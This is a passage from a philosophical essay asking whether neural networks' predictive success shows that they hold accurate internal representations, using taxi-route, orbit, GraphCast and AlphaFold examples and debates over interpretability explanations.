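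The probabilities are a bigger problem for the argument, because its conclusion depends on how often a network can succeed without representing its subject accurately. Suppose that 90% of networks with accurate internal representations succeed, that only 10% of the others do, and that 40% of all networks succeed. Then 37.5% of all networks are accurate, as are 84% of the successful ones. If 35% of the inaccurate networks succeed instead, and the other two figures stay the same, only about 9% of all networks are accurate, and only about 20% of the successful ones.

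Whether adequate behaviour requires an internal model of the world depends on what counts as adequate. The taxi network chose legal turns almost every time even though its internal map contained impossible streets, and the first orbit network predicted positions very well without a consistent law of force. Regularities in the training data were enough for both networks because the test cases resembled the training cases. If adequate behaviour includes coping with detours, the taxi network fails, and a network that succeeds is much more likely to have an accurate map of the streets.

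Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the representations correspond to things "in the training data (and thus in the natural world)". The street and orbit examples show that representations can correspond to things in the training data without corresponding to things in the natural world. Manhattan's shortest routes come from the natural world, but they omit most of the evidence of how its streets connect.

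The argument's strength may also vary by subject. Sprenger (2015) concluded in *The probabilistic no miracles argument* that, in science, it depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories have been. Something similar should hold for networks. Predictions about new proteins, which experiments can check, are better evidence of an internal model than predictions of the next word in text much like the training text.

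*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues for a weaker conclusion, that predictive success supports only the existence of "quasi-representations", internal states that would be representations if they were also about something. Its example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather. GraphCast could have states that vary with the weather in a way that explains its forecasts, and we could accept this without deciding whether those states are about the weather. Even people who doubt that science describes an unobservable reality could accept this argument. It is more plausible than the original, but it drops the claim that the states are about something, which Peschl and Riegler deny and their opponents want to establish.

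Some philosophers of science hold that we can learn about a target from a model only if the model represents it, and *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) discusses whether deep networks can represent their targets. A scientist who hopes to discover how proteins fold by studying AlphaFold 2 needs, besides good predictions, internal states that correspond to proteins closely enough to support conclusions about them. Someone who only needs the shape of one protein can check the prediction in a laboratory without settling whether the network represents proteins.

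Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the states it describes pass intervention tests, they think it would be a remarkable coincidence if it did not match what the network does. They also expect only one such explanation to exist. However, Méloux and colleagues studied small XOR networks and found that many incompatible explanations of the same network passed every test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as one that matches its network layer by layer, but researchers who agree that the numbers lie on circles still disagree about whether similar networks add angles or take midpoints.
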